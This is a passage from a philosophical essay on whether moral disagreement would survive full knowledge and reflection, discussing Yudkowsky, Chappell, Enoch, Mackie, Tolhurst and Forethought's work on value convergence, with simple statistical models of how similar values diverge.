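In another version, Bob grew up as a Christian and now thinks his upbringing should not influence his moral views, but it still does. When he weighs the considerations for and against abortion, it sways him toward one side without his noticing, and he mistakes the result for a conclusion from his present beliefs. Lack of introspective access matters most in this version, because Bob is wrong by a standard he already accepts but cannot discover this by introspection. A friend might notice the error before he does, although Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed over how far to trust Bob's own account of his morals.

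Or Bob may believe that God's word determines what is right and that the Bible prohibits abortion. Yudkowsky regards this as a mistake about what morality is, and a damaging one, because it leads Bob to adopt many moral rules he would otherwise have no reason to hold. A believer would deny that it is a mistake. Even if Yudkowsky is right about God, Bob might keep the rules after he stops believing the theory, since many people who lose their faith keep much of the morality they learned with it.

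### What Bob and Sally would say

Yudkowsky then imagined how the two would describe their dispute if they were unrealistically sophisticated. When Sally asks, Bob says he thinks most humans could be persuaded that abortion is wrong. Sally expects that most humans would instead agree with her if they knew the facts and arguments she knows. Bob infers that they have a moral disagreement, because each is making a claim about a morality they believe they share.

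Sally points out that this doesn't follow. Neither can report their own moral frame of reference by introspection, or work out everything it implies, so they may be wrong to think they mean the same thing by "right". Bob replies that an exact match is unnecessary. If their moralities are the same "up to the third decimal place", or similar enough to give the same answer about abortion, they can assume they are asking the same question. Sally agrees to do so until somebody proves otherwise.

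If two people arguing about abortion have the same morality, at least one of them has misjudged what it implies. If their moralities differ slightly but would give the same answer on abortion, they can still argue about that answer, and at least one of them is wrong. But their moralities may differ so much that each person has correctly worked out their own. In that case, they would both be mistaken in thinking that they disagree.

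Chappell supposes that Bob's norms forbid abortion while Sally's allow it, which describes only this last case. Bob and Sally cannot tell by introspection whether they are in it, so they have a reason to keep arguing. One of them may discover an error by doing so.

Yudkowsky reserved the last case for beings such as a paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that values nothing except the number of paperclips. A machine that maximised pencils might compete with it for materials, but the two would share no question to disagree about. He thought "We have nothing to argue about, we are only different optimization processes" was an extreme thing to say to another human being, and that people should not use it to dismiss humans whose arguments they dislike. His advice to presume a shared morality is sensible, but it is not evidence that people have one.

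For evidence, Yudkowsky relied on what he called the psychological unity of humankind, an argument from evolutionary biology. A complicated piece of the brain depends on many genes, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. A new gene that is useful only in combination with others can hardly spread unless nearly everyone already has the others. Humans should therefore share their complicated mental machinery and differ mostly in small adjustments to it. Yudkowsky says that if three people find a pie, all three will think of giving each person a third.

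A psychopath might still insist on having the whole pie. Yudkowsky thinks even this psychopath shares a morality with other people if, once fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about them. Yudkowsky allows that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. He would take it himself if he learned that his ability to care was damaged.

### Whether people are alike enough

Readers of the posts doubted that humans are as similar as this requires. One described a machine that receives an object and makes as many copies of it as possible. If it receives a paperclip, it becomes a paperclip maximiser, while an identical machine that receives a pencil becomes a pencil maximiser. If people acquire their values even partly this way, people with the same inherited machinery could develop different moralities in different cultures. This seems to me the most serious gap in the evolutionary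 argument, which is about inherited machinery and covers little of what people learn with it.

A different objection concerned the pill, which Yudkowsky had said he would take partly because he wanted to stay with humanity. A reader replied that Yudkowsky's ability to believe in a personal creator was damaged compared with other humans', and asked whether he wanted a pill for that too. Wanting to resemble other people would be a reason to take both pills. To take one and refuse the other, Yudkowsky has to judge which of his differences from the majority are defects, and he can only make that judgement with his own values.

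In another exchange, one commenter said he did not eat steak because he was unsure what his own morality implied about animals that may feel pain and fear death. He asked whether facts about the brains of cattle could bring him and meat-eaters to agree. Two others answered that they could accept what he had said about cattle and still think it reasonable to eat steak. Yudkowsky could reply that they had not yet heard the argument that would change their minds. That may be true, but he could say the same about any dispute, and it doesn't help us estimate how many disputes would end.

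He was more cautious when readers pressed him. He said he was claiming only that people typically underestimate their psychological unity, not that all humans would end up with the same morality. He also pointed out that he had designed coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what an AI should aim at, partly for the case where people want different things.

Ord wanted a statement of the theory that other people could apply and criticise. He asked for a one-sentence statement of which natural facts correspond to one person's judgement that another should do something, followed by a paragraph or two to clear up ambiguities. Another commenter, Steven, proposed that when X judges that Y should do Z, X is judging that Z solves the problem defined by the mental machinery X and Y share for judging what is desirable. A participant in a later forum discussion, OpenThreadGuy's *Stupid Questions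 Open Thread Round 2* (2012), said that Yudkowsky agreed with this formula.

A reader immediately raised several difficulties with Steven's formula. People judge that a murderous psychopath should not kill, even if they are sure that he will never accept this. Under the formula, they would be asserting that he shares their moral machinery, which they may know to be false. The formula also doesn't explain how a long list of concerns amounts to one problem. An act may leave one person with less fun and others with more, and something has to determine how to weigh these effects against each other. It is also unclear whether the problem is the one a person has now or the one she would arrive at after all her reflection.

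A participant in OpenThreadGuy's thread asked the more basic question of whether there is one computation for everybody or one for each person, which may or may not be the same. Yudkowsky's writings can suggest either. The murder pill example requires only that each speaker's word "right" keep a fixed meaning. But Bob and Sally can disagree only if they mean the same thing by "right", or nearly the same thing, and whether they do depends on how alike they are.

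### Whether people who cannot be moved still disagree

Chappell was not satisfied by the reply to his objection. He had never denied that people can be wrong about their own moral commitments. In the case he had imagined, Bob's commitments really did prohibit abortion, and Chappell thought that Bob and Sally could still disagree, even if one or both of them were impervious to rational argument. In a later discussion he described two people on opposite sides of the abortion question whom no additional information would move. Yudkowsky's view implies that they are not really disagreeing. Chappell thought this was a mistake about the concept of morality, because each of them is trying to conform to a standard outside themselves, and they can share that aim while differing irresolvably about what the standard requires.

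He also thought Yudkowsky allowed for only a superficial kind of error. On Yudkowsky's account, Bob can be wrong about what his fundamental values are and what they imply, but not in having those values. Chappell found this implausible, since a person can sensibly doubt whether even her most considered values are right. Another problem is that if Bob holds inconsistent moral beliefs that no argument could dislodge, the inconsistency appears to become part of his true morality.

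Chappell asked what would make it true that Bob is miscalculating and not just running a different computation. A commenter suggested that if Bob is miscalculating, he will correct his mistake when someone shows it to him, whereas if the computations differ, he and Sally will be enemies. Chappell replied that different corrections might lead Bob to different conclusions, which is a general problem for extrapolation.

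Yudkowsky's account has the odd consequence that if Bob and Sally still gave opposite verdicts under ideal conditions, they would have been answering different questions all along. Moral disagreement would then always disappear with enough knowledge, but sometimes only because it no longer counted as disagreement. Bob would still want a law against abortion, and Sally would still oppose it. Stevenson would call this a disagreement in interest, and calling it something else would not help anyone who hopes that inquiry will end the conflict. Yudkowsky's expectation that such conflicts are rare among humans matters more than what he calls them, and it depends on the claim of psychological unity.

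### Calling a value terminal because its cause is hidden

One participant in the 2012 discussion doubted that everyone's morality would develop into the same thing, citing the repugnant conclusion, the claim that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one. Some thinkers accept this conclusion and others reject any theory that implies it, and the participant did not expect more reflection to make them agree. Another participant answered by listing things humans have in common. For instance, parents everywhere use baby talk, and people on the other side of the world still perform *Macbeth*. But two people can be equally gripped by *Macbeth* and still disagree about what a murderer deserves.

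The doubter then gave a personal example. He thought getting angry was generally deeply blameworthy, while many of his friends thought it blameworthy not to get angry at outrageous things. As far as he could tell, nothing deeper explained the disagreement.

The reply was that people call something a terminal value by default when they can't find a justification for it. They perceive little of their own mental processes, so failing to find a reason is poor evidence that there isn't one. The friends could also understand each other. Everybody can see why people admire staying calm as humble or merciful, and getting angry as loyal or courageous. On this account, the two sides have the same intuitions but rely on them to different degrees.

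Carl may say that he values desert for its own sake only because he has never noticed what makes him think so, and an argument directed at the unnoticed reason might change his mind. But the hidden cause might instead be a quick temper, or something he learned as a child and would still endorse, and Ben may have nothing like it. If Carl can't see what produces his belief, he can't be sure that it would survive further reflection, but his ignorance doesn't show that it wouldn't.

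The point about degrees supports the doubter's view. People who give different weights to mercy and loyalty may permanently disagree about anger, just as Nadia and Omar may disagree about foreign aid. The doubter said that people can "understand without agreeing, and be similar without being the same". He had met many people whose moral beliefs seemed too far apart to be explained only by errors in working them out. Another participant replied that we should expect such errors where tribal loyalties are involved, but gave no way to tell how much of the difference the errors explain.

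## The view that some moral disagreement would survive full knowledge

Ben and Carl might correct every error caused by loyalty, self-interest and poor evidence and still disagree about executions because they value different things. Some philosophers who firmly believe in moral truth expect real disputes to persist in this way. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) defends an uncompromising moral realism but finds it very unlikely that all moral disagreement would disappear if people got their non-moral facts right. He doubts that teaching a Nazi the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation would lead him to support human rights.

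### Different starting points

Suppose Ann learns that each execution prevents two murders. She can't infer whether to execute anyone until she adds a moral premise, such as her rule that a net saving of lives justifies an execution. She can then deduce a verdict from the rule and the number, and she can also use logic to find out whether two of her rules conflict. But logic can't supply a first moral premise if she has none, or rule out one that conflicts with nothing else she believes.

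The argument for radical disagreement builds on this.

1. People reach moral verdicts by combining moral starting points with facts.
2. Facts and logic can count against a starting point only by showing that it conflicts with something else the person accepts.
3. Two sets of starting points can each be free of conflict and consistent with all the facts, yet lead to opposite verdicts.
4. Two people who hold them could therefore know all the non-moral facts, reason perfectly and still disagree.

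Nadia and Omar's dispute over foreign aid is an example. Doctors and economists can tell them how many foreigners a given sum would cure, but they can't work out from those figures whether a fellow citizen should count twice as much as a foreigner, as Nadia thinks, or twenty times as much, as Omar does. Both can apply their rule indefinitely without contradicting themselves.

People are less rigid than the second premise implies, because nobody reasons from a short list of axioms. Omar also has opinions about particular cases, and he may find that he can't reconcile the number 20 with what he thinks he owes a foreign neighbour. Reflection could therefore change his view considerably. But it would end the dispute only if it brought him and Nadia to the same number, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee that.

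The argument also establishes only that radical disagreement is possible. If Yudkowsky is right about the psychological unity of humankind, perhaps no two people have starting points far enough apart to produce it. Philosophers have looked for actual examples among the Hopi and in the honour culture of the American South, and Brian Leiter has looked for them among philosophers.

Enoch objects that such arguments arbitrarily separate moral beliefs from other beliefs. If there are moral facts, someone with a false moral belief is mistaken about a fact, even if his other beliefs are true. If there is a correct weight to give fellow citizens, at least one of Nadia and Omar has it wrong. This is a good objection to using the argument against realism, but it doesn't help answer whether learning more about aid would bring Nadia and Omar to agree. To answer that, we have to leave the moral facts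 out of what they learn, as Davis does.

### The coherent Caligula

Nadia and Omar differ only in degree. Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the notoriously cruel Roman emperor. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, and he makes no mistake of fact or logic in pursuing that aim.

The usual list of errors doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with Caligula. He knows what pain is like. Williams's test of vivid imagination might have exposed a mistake in Stevenson's cold man, but Caligula vividly pictures his victims' agony and wants more of it. Someone might call him inconsistent for avoiding pain himself, but he can reply that he has never claimed that pain is bad, only that he dislikes his own.

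The American philosopher Sharon Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. She accepts that if Caligula really is coherent, he has reason to torture people, a conclusion many people find repellent. Everybody else can still have excellent reasons to stop him.

Street also discusses a character of Parfit's who cares about his own pain unless it will come on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog reply to her article *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, considers a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. As Street points out, his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. This makes him much less coherent than a one-line description suggests. Caligula may have the same problem, because it is much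 easier to call him coherent than to describe a whole human life in which his cruelty conflicts with nothing else he wants.

If a fully rational Caligula is possible, Smith was wrong to think that all fully rational people would want the same things. Smith could reply that Caligula must have made a mistake in his deliberation, even if nobody can identify it. The example can't settle this, because people who disagree about what rationality requires will also disagree about whether Caligula is fully rational.

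A realist like Enoch can accept that Caligula is perfectly consistent and still say that he is wrong. Enoch notes that there are plenty of crazy but consistent views in physics, and nobody takes them to show that physics has no facts. Caligula threatens realism only if moral truth depends on what would motivate people. Some philosophers hold that a person ought to do something only if he would be motivated to do it under suitable conditions. On that view, it would not be true that Caligula ought to stop, and Harman said that it is not true of Hitler that he ought not to have done what he did. Enoch regards this as clearly false, and says that a realist has no reason to accept the premise about motivation.

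Caligula is also a test case for Yudkowsky's suggestion that people whose moralities differ enough have nothing to disagree about. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined groups who all use the word "good" to commend things but apply it by criteria that hardly overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that they would still disagree when they argued over what to call good. By this standard, if Caligula calls torture good and means to recommend it, he disagrees with the rest of us. Hare concluded that moral disagreements are more like clashes of commands than conflicts of belief. Realists such as Boyd reply that two groups can use a word for the same property even if one of them is badly wrong about which things have it.

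### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie's "argument from relativity" (1977) starts from the well-known variation in moral codes between societies, periods and social classes. He granted that disagreement by itself proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they speculate from inadequate evidence, while moral codes differ because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He found this explanation more plausible than the idea that all societies perceive the same objective values, most of them badly.

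If Mackie is right about the cause of moral disagreement, learning more facts may leave many disagreements unresolved. A monogamous couple could learn everything about how polygamous households work and still practice monogamy and approve of it. But they would also learn why they approve of it, and people sometimes lose confidence in an opinion when they discover that it came from habit. So his explanation makes radical disagreement more likely but doesn't establish it.

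Smyth goes further and says that the actual diversity of moral views is no evidence about whether ideal reasoners would disagree, because we can't know what such beings would believe. This seems too strong if ideal conditions are only very good human ones. If two groups had corrected many of their errors and come no closer to agreement, that would be some reason to expect them to keep disagreeing.

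Folke Tersman points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, that Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether there are moral facts. People could approve of monogamy out of habit whether or not monogamy is objectively right. The explanation implies at most that we don't need moral facts to account for the variety of moral codes, which is a much weaker claim than that there are none.

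The weaker conclusion could still count against moral realism as part of a larger theory. If ways of life also explain why moral codes have grown more alike, Smith and Huemer lose their evidence that people are converging on the truth. And if a theory of this kind explained why people form moral convictions at all, it would support Harman's argument that we should not posit moral facts, because we don't need them to explain anything we observe.

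Enoch thinks realists can explain the variety of moral codes just as well, mainly by self-interest. His example is Peter Singer and Peter Unger's view that people should donate nearly everything they have to fight famine, and that those who don't are behaving nearly as badly as murderers. Even if this is true, it is not surprising that hardly anyone believes it, because anyone who did would have to give up most of what they own or admit to being a terrible person. Enoch adds that disagreement that went against people's interests would be much more surprising, for instance if the American South had condemned slavery while the North saw nothing wrong with it.

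Smyth replies that this explanation may hurt realists more than it helps them. If interest and habit distort moral beliefs so easily, they have probably distorted the realist's beliefs too. She needs to explain how she came to see the truth when whole societies missed it. Otherwise, even if her beliefs are true, she seems to have reached them by luck. Huemer attempts such an explanation when he claims that liberal views run against our natural biases. Enoch's list of the ways people go wrong doesn't explain why any particular person would be right.

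### Tolhurst's possible opponent

William Tolhurst published an argument in 1987 that challenges the justification of moral beliefs. It relies only on the possibility of disagreement, so it needs no evidence about real societies.

1. If a person's belief is justified, there could not be anyone who resembles her in every epistemically relevant respect, meaning every respect that bears on how well founded the belief is, and who believes the opposite.
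2. For any moral belief that a person holds, there could be someone who shares all her non-moral beliefs and reasons equally well, but believes the opposite.
3. That opponent would resemble her in every epistemically relevant respect.
4. Therefore no moral belief is justified.

The first premise combines two principles. Risberg and Tersman (2019) quote one of them in *A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*: two people who are alike in all these respects can't both be justified in believing opposite things. The other principle has to ensure that if either person is justified, both are. Together, the principles imply that neither person is justified.

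Suppose Ann believes that it is wrong to torture people for fun. By the second premise, there could be someone who knows everything she knows and thinks as clearly as she does, but disagrees. This could be an imagined Caligula who believes torture is permissible and doesn't merely enjoy it. By the third premise, nothing relevant distinguishes them, so Ann's belief isn't justified. The argument applies even though almost everyone agrees with her and her opponent doesn't exist.

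This does not show that torture is permissible, or that there is no truth about whether it is. Tolhurst concluded that if there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in, people have no access to them. He intended the argument to apply only to moral beliefs as realists understand them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of the premises mentions realism and that he did not explain how another theory would avoid the conclusion.

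Someone could reject the first premise by arguing that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one conclusion. Two historians might read the same documents, reason carefully and reach opposite conclusions about who started a war, and perhaps both are justified. This is more plausible for an unclear question about a war than for torture, where few people would say that Ann and Caligula are equally justified.

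Tolhurst thought the best reply was to reject the third premise by supposing that people have a special ability to detect moral truth. Ann could then have an advantage over her opponent even though they know the same facts and reason equally well, like the advantage a person with normal colour vision has over an equally clever person who is colour-blind. He warned that a realist who says this would "incur a significant theoretical debt". We can test colour vision by asking people to sort objects whose surfaces we have measured with an instrument, but the only apparent sign that Ann has the moral ability is that she gives the verdicts we think are right.

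Parfit, a realist, felt the same difficulty. He asked how we could be so special if many people could not recognise moral truths even in ideal conditions. Tolhurst left the matter open. He thought it depended on whether a realist theory that includes the special ability to recognise moral truths explains moral and non-moral phenomena better than its rivals, and no single argument about disagreement can decide that.

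### Whether both sides could be free of error

These arguments require that two people could disagree without either making an error, and realists can question whether that is possible. Enoch points out that this depends on what counts as an error. If only inconsistency counts, such disagreements are easy to imagine but prove little. If any false belief counts, realists will say there are none, because one side must have a false moral belief. An opponent of realism needs a standard between these two.

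Suppose the standard is that neither side lacks evidence or has reasoned badly. Enoch then asks us to imagine that Joan and John, both careful and intelligent, do the same long calculation and get different results. We can't find an error in either one's work, but we still conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, because we already believe that the calculation has only one right answer. Now suppose Dana thinks the state should criminalise certain drugs and Dan thinks it should not. Someone who already believes that this question has a right answer can likewise conclude from the disagreement alone that one of them has made a mistake. Anyone who insists that neither has made a mistake is assuming that realism is false.

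The comparison with arithmetic helps realists less than it seems to. Joan and John can usually find the mistake by checking each other's work, and people have found so many mistakes this way that there is good reason to suspect a hidden one when the next two people get different answers. Moral disputes have no comparable record. Enoch says that he would trust arithmetic even if Joan and John never found their mistake, but that trust would be harder to keep if nobody had ever found one in any such case. He concedes that for people undecided about realism, an apparently faultless disagreement is some evidence against it.

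Risberg and Tersman raise a different problem. *Moral disagreement scepticism leveled* (Dixon 2021) uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Most philosophers think that both should become much less confident or suspend judgement. Conciliationism is the view that people should do this whenever they disagree with someone equally well placed to know the answer.

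If conciliationism is true, flawless people could not go on disagreeing. Suppose Ben and Carl are in ideal conditions and each knows that the other has made no error. According to conciliationism, they should both stop being sure about executions. If Carl stays sure, he is ignoring evidence, so he isn't in ideal conditions. This is a particular problem for Davis's definition of deep disagreement, because that definition requires the parties to be certain that neither has a shortcoming.

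A sceptic about moral knowledge could reject conciliationism and say that Ben and Carl may both keep their beliefs. But then perhaps both beliefs are justified, and the disagreement no longer shows that neither has moral knowledge. Risberg and Tersman conclude that the usual sceptical argument fails either way. They replace it with one that requires only that some people would *fail to agree* in ideal conditions, which can happen without lasting disagreement. Two people who both suspend judgement have failed to agree, just as two agnostics don't agree about whether God exists.

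Full knowledge might replace a moral disagreement with shared uncertainty. This would not settle the question of executions, as some people hoped inquiry would, because neither side would have learned the answer. It might not end the conflict either. A person can suspend belief about whether murderers deserve death and still want them to die, just as Caligula could become unsure whether torture is wrong and enjoy it as much as before. Opposed desires are enough for a disagreement in Stevenson's sense.

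Realists can also say that some disputes have no right answer, because a moral term may be vague or two values may be impossible to compare. In such disputes, neither side has necessarily missed a truth. Hassan's example of whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity may be one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty is that people don't disagree most fiercely where vagueness is most likely. Competent people would probably notice that a question had no definite answer and stop being confident about it.

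Enoch adds that if it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then campaigners who say it definitely is and those who say it definitely isn't are both wrong, so the realist has to explain two mistakes instead of one. And if most serious moral disputes have no determinate answer, there may be very few moral truths for the realist to defend.

### Lasting disagreement and moral truth

Even if some moral disagreement would persist under ideal conditions, there could still be moral truth, because one side may simply be wrong and beyond persuading. To conclude that there is no moral truth, we would have to add something like Wiggins's principle that people in favourable circumstances converge on truths. Enoch sees no reason to accept that people must be able to settle every moral question that has an answer. He thinks some moral disagreement probably goes "all the way down", with no method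 that would bring both sides to agree, but he remains a realist.

He recognises that if flawless people can miss the moral truth, realists have to explain how anyone knows it. He regards this general problem about moral knowledge as the most serious one his view faces. Russ Shafer-Landau, also a realist, says that a theory on which nobody could know the moral facts has "about zero appeal". But realists don't have to claim that we can know every moral fact. They can say that people know pain is bad but may never know whether Ben or Carl is right about desert.

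The absence of moral truth also doesn't imply that people would go on disagreeing. Even if Mackie is right that there are no moral facts, humans might have such similar desires that, with full information, they would all settle on the same code. Street has argued that evolution explains much of our present agreement about basic values better than objective truths do. People could also come to agree about punishment without discovering anything about it, for instance if everyone who shares Carl's view of desert died tomorrow.

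Philosophers disagree about realism and scepticism as stubbornly as they do about moral questions, so the argument from lasting disagreement to scepticism also applies to scepticism itself. Dixon asks us to suppose that ethicists don't know whether abortion is wrong because they can't resolve their disagreement about it. They also can't agree on whether they know the answer, so by the same reasoning the sceptic doesn't know that they lack this knowledge. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have established moral scepticism, but it gives us no reason to expect that Ben and Carl would ever agree.

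## The view that present moral agreement is partly an illusion

Ben and Carl know that they disagree, but Ann and Carl may never learn that they want different things. Counting only open disputes would therefore underestimate how far apart people's values are. The size of the error depends on how many present agreements resemble Ann and Carl's.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in their Forethought essay on convergence that present moral agreement is partly an illusion. They say that people mostly agree about things that are useful for almost any purpose, that people have reasons to conform, that nobody has reflected much so far, and that even a long list of shared priorities eventually runs out. They also set a demanding standard for agreement by asking whether people's values would become similar enough to produce a "mostly great" future. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the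 series that contains the essay, defines this as a future that achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. Two people could agree on nearly every political question of their lifetimes and still not meet this standard.

### Agreement about what is useful

People with different values can agree to promote health, money and control over their own lives, because these help with almost any aim. Forethought expects this kind of agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue their terminal values directly.

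Such agreements are common in politics and law. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called them "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. For instance, people may support a law that protects endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want to keep ecosystems stable, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein thought such agreements were often good, because they let judges who will never share a theory of justice decide a case together, and let citizens live under the same laws without first settling their deepest disputes.

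Two people may support a law protecting plant species, one because she wants medicines and the other because he believes in duties to nature. They agree about the law, but it is an illusion that they share the values behind it and will therefore agree about the next case. If chemists learned to make every useful compound without plants, she would lose her reason for protecting the species, while he would keep his.

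Some agreement may also be insincere. Forethought notes that people who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade or cooperate with others, and that groups with openly different views are more likely to come into conflict. Most undemocratic countries now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. Agreement that depends on pressure might end when the pressure does. But outward conformity can eventually become sincere belief, as it did among the Mormons on polygamy. Someone who sincerely opposes polygamy would not necessarily change her mind if the government stopped opposing it.

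The argument about priorities doesn't depend on people's motives. Suppose two groups with different values each list the improvements they want to see in the world, most urgent first. Both lists might begin with easily curable diseases, followed by extreme poverty. They could match for many more items before the next item on one list would rule out most of what the other group hoped for. Forethought adds that on many important questions people currently neither agree nor disagree, because they have never formed a view. Their silence on these questions is easily mistaken for agreement.

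### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, explains how people could differ a great deal without noticing. Scandinavian countries rank as the happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life seems. The single word "happier" is still enough for most purposes, because a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain by any of these measures.

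Two children might learn the word "happy" from the same examples, which fit more than one rule. One might attach the word mainly to being satisfied with one's life, and the other mainly to good feelings. They might agree on 99.9% of the questions they ever discuss, and then disagree over whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

Alexander thinks that people learn morality in much the same way. Under nearly every moral system, stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, and people find a system plausible largely because it fits familiar cases like these. He compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track and then split toward opposite sides of the region. A passenger who stays on the shared stretch doesn't need to know which line she is on.

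People whose moral views have long seemed to agree can suddenly disagree when they face a new kind of choice. Suppose one utilitarian wants the greatest total well-being and another wants the greatest average. While the number of people stays fixed, the total is the average multiplied by that number, so the two rank every option identically. They could discuss hospitals and taxes for years without finding any difference between their views. But they would disagree if they had to choose between a world of 10 billion people with 50 units of well-being each and a world of 40 billion people with 20 units each. The first would prefer the larger population, because its total is 800 billion units rather than 500 billion, and the second would prefer the smaller one, because its average is higher.

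Population is also a question for the present. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. A total utilitarian might regard the change to small families as an enormous loss of well-being. Forethought allows that a utilitarian could dispute this, but hardly anyone in ordinary politics has considered the question.

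Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism*, found many choices of this kind within consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Some researchers had proposed consequentialism as a guide for machines that make moral decisions. Shulman and his colleagues replied that it contains numerous "free variables", which a person has to set before it gives any definite advice, and that people's intuitions conflict about how to set them. Forethought makes the same point about classical utilitarianism, the version that aims at the greatest total pleasure. Two people who accept it still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what sorts of brain or other physical structure produce those experiences most efficiently. Parfit doubted that quenching a thirst, listening to music and reading a tragedy share any distinctive quality,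 so people who agree that pleasure matters may still disagree about what the word means.

Shulman and colleagues also compared machines built to follow one explicit theory with human supporters of the same theory. The human supporters usually have ordinary scruples as well, and ignore the theory when it recommends something monstrous. Two people who profess different theories may therefore behave alike partly because neither really follows their theory. In a companion paper, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton warn that motives which once made a machine behave harmlessly may have catastrophic effects after its knowledge, abilities and surroundings change. Similarly, people who gained much greater power might act in ways their allies did not expect.

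### How much a small difference costs

Alexander took his title from a statistical fact. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. A simple calculation shows how much this implies about people with similar values.

Suppose that Grace and Hugh each score every possible policy on their own scale. Their scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and each person's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A policy that Grace scores at *x* therefore gets 0.9*x* from Hugh on average. If Grace picks her favourite from 100 policies drawn at random, she scores it at 2.51 on average and Hugh scores it at 2.26. That is a tenth lower than the average of 2.51 that Hugh would have given his own favourite.

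If there are a million policies, Grace scores her favourite at 4.86 on average and Hugh scores it at 4.38. The gap has grown from about a quarter of a point to half a point, but Hugh still loses only a tenth of the score he would give his own favourite. He is also much better off with Grace's choice from a million policies than with his own choice from a hundred. The two would usually pick different favourites, but neither would lose much if the other chose. So a high correlation that falls short of 1 is not enough to show that people with similar values would be appalled by each other's ideal worlds.

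A more pessimistic conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that value rises much faster than these scores do. Forethought thinks a few kinds of experience probably produce far more value for the resources they use than all the others, so that the vast majority produce less than half as much as the best. Suppose each extra point multiplies a policy's value by ten. Then a policy that scores 2.26 is worth 56% as much as one that scores 2.51, but a policy that scores 4.38 is worth only 33% as much as one that scores 4.86. If Forethought's threshold is half the value of the best available policy, Grace's typical choice from a hundred policies would pass by Hugh's standards, but her typical choice from a million would not.

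The other assumption is that the correlation holds only among familiar policies. If Grace's and Hugh's scores for a million new policies are unrelated, Hugh gives her favourite 0 on average, no better than a random policy. If the correlation among the new policies is −0.5, he gives it −2.43 on average and would much prefer that she had never had the choice. This can happen, as with the two utilitarians, whose rankings match perfectly until the size of the population varies.

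Alexander seems to have had something like this in mind, because he ends up doubting his own metaphor. He points out that the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas a religious believer would consider a universe full of euphoric nervous tissue an abomination. We can't determine from the statistics whether the future will resemble the first calculation or the second, because that depends on the particular values and technologies involved.

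*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* claims that the parts of happiness already conflict in ordinary life. It describes the most meaningful life as a constant struggle against adversity, and says that people give up positive emotion for every bit of meaning they gain. This is probably too strong, since illness and loneliness can deprive people of both. If it were true, people who cared more about meaning would already quarrel openly with people who cared more about feeling good, and less hidden disagreement would be left to emerge in the future.

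Hugh's loss also depends on whether he and Grace must live with a single policy. Forethought imagines a future in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would have nearly everything they wanted. Hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom might also agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. With bargains like these, people would lose much less when illusory agreement ended, even though their values would be no more alike.

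### Drift and pull

Grace and Hugh have fixed values in these calculations. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect people's values to change as they reflect, and they think people have hardly begun to reflect. Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still near each other, whichever way they went. After a hundred miles they may be far apart, even if their directions differed only slightly.

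A footnote to the essay gives a more exact version, in which each person's moral views follow a random walk on a plane. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long leaves them ten times as far apart. If they walked in straight lines instead, they would separate faster, in proportion to how far they had walked.

The same thing happens on a line. Suppose two people start at the same point and each repeatedly steps left or right at random. Every pair of steps adds 2 to the average squared distance between them, so after *n* steps each, their typical distance is √(2*n*), or about 45 after 1,000 steps.

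Suppose that at each step, something also pulls each person a tenth of the way toward a common point. This shrinks the distance between the two people by a tenth, which multiplies the average squared distance by 0.81 before the random steps add 2. The average squared distance levels off at 2/0.19, or about 10.5, so the typical distance stays at about 3.2 however long they go on reflecting.

The units are arbitrary, and neither model defines how far apart two people must be before they disagree about slavery or taxes. But longer reflection always increases average divergence unless there is a pull, in which case the increase soon stops. Forethought's walk assumes little or no pull, which an optimist would deny.

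Some pull toward moral agreement clearly exists. If Ann and Ben both learn the true figure for deterrence, they reach the same verdict instead of changing their views at random. Correcting any other shared error should have a similar effect. Forethought accepts that better reasoning would remove many factual and logical mistakes, and expects advanced AI to help. The dispute is over whether anything also draws people's terminal values together.

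A participant in an online discussion about how to shape the far future predicted a lot of convergence on questions such as whether it is wrong to enslave people, and much less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Differences over ice cream matter little, because people can live differently. He expected convergence because human brains are very similar, people with conflicting values can negotiate, and moral views have moved closer together even though modern life is already extreme compared with the conditions in which humans evolved. If strange circumstances drove people's values apart, one might expect to see more divergence by now.

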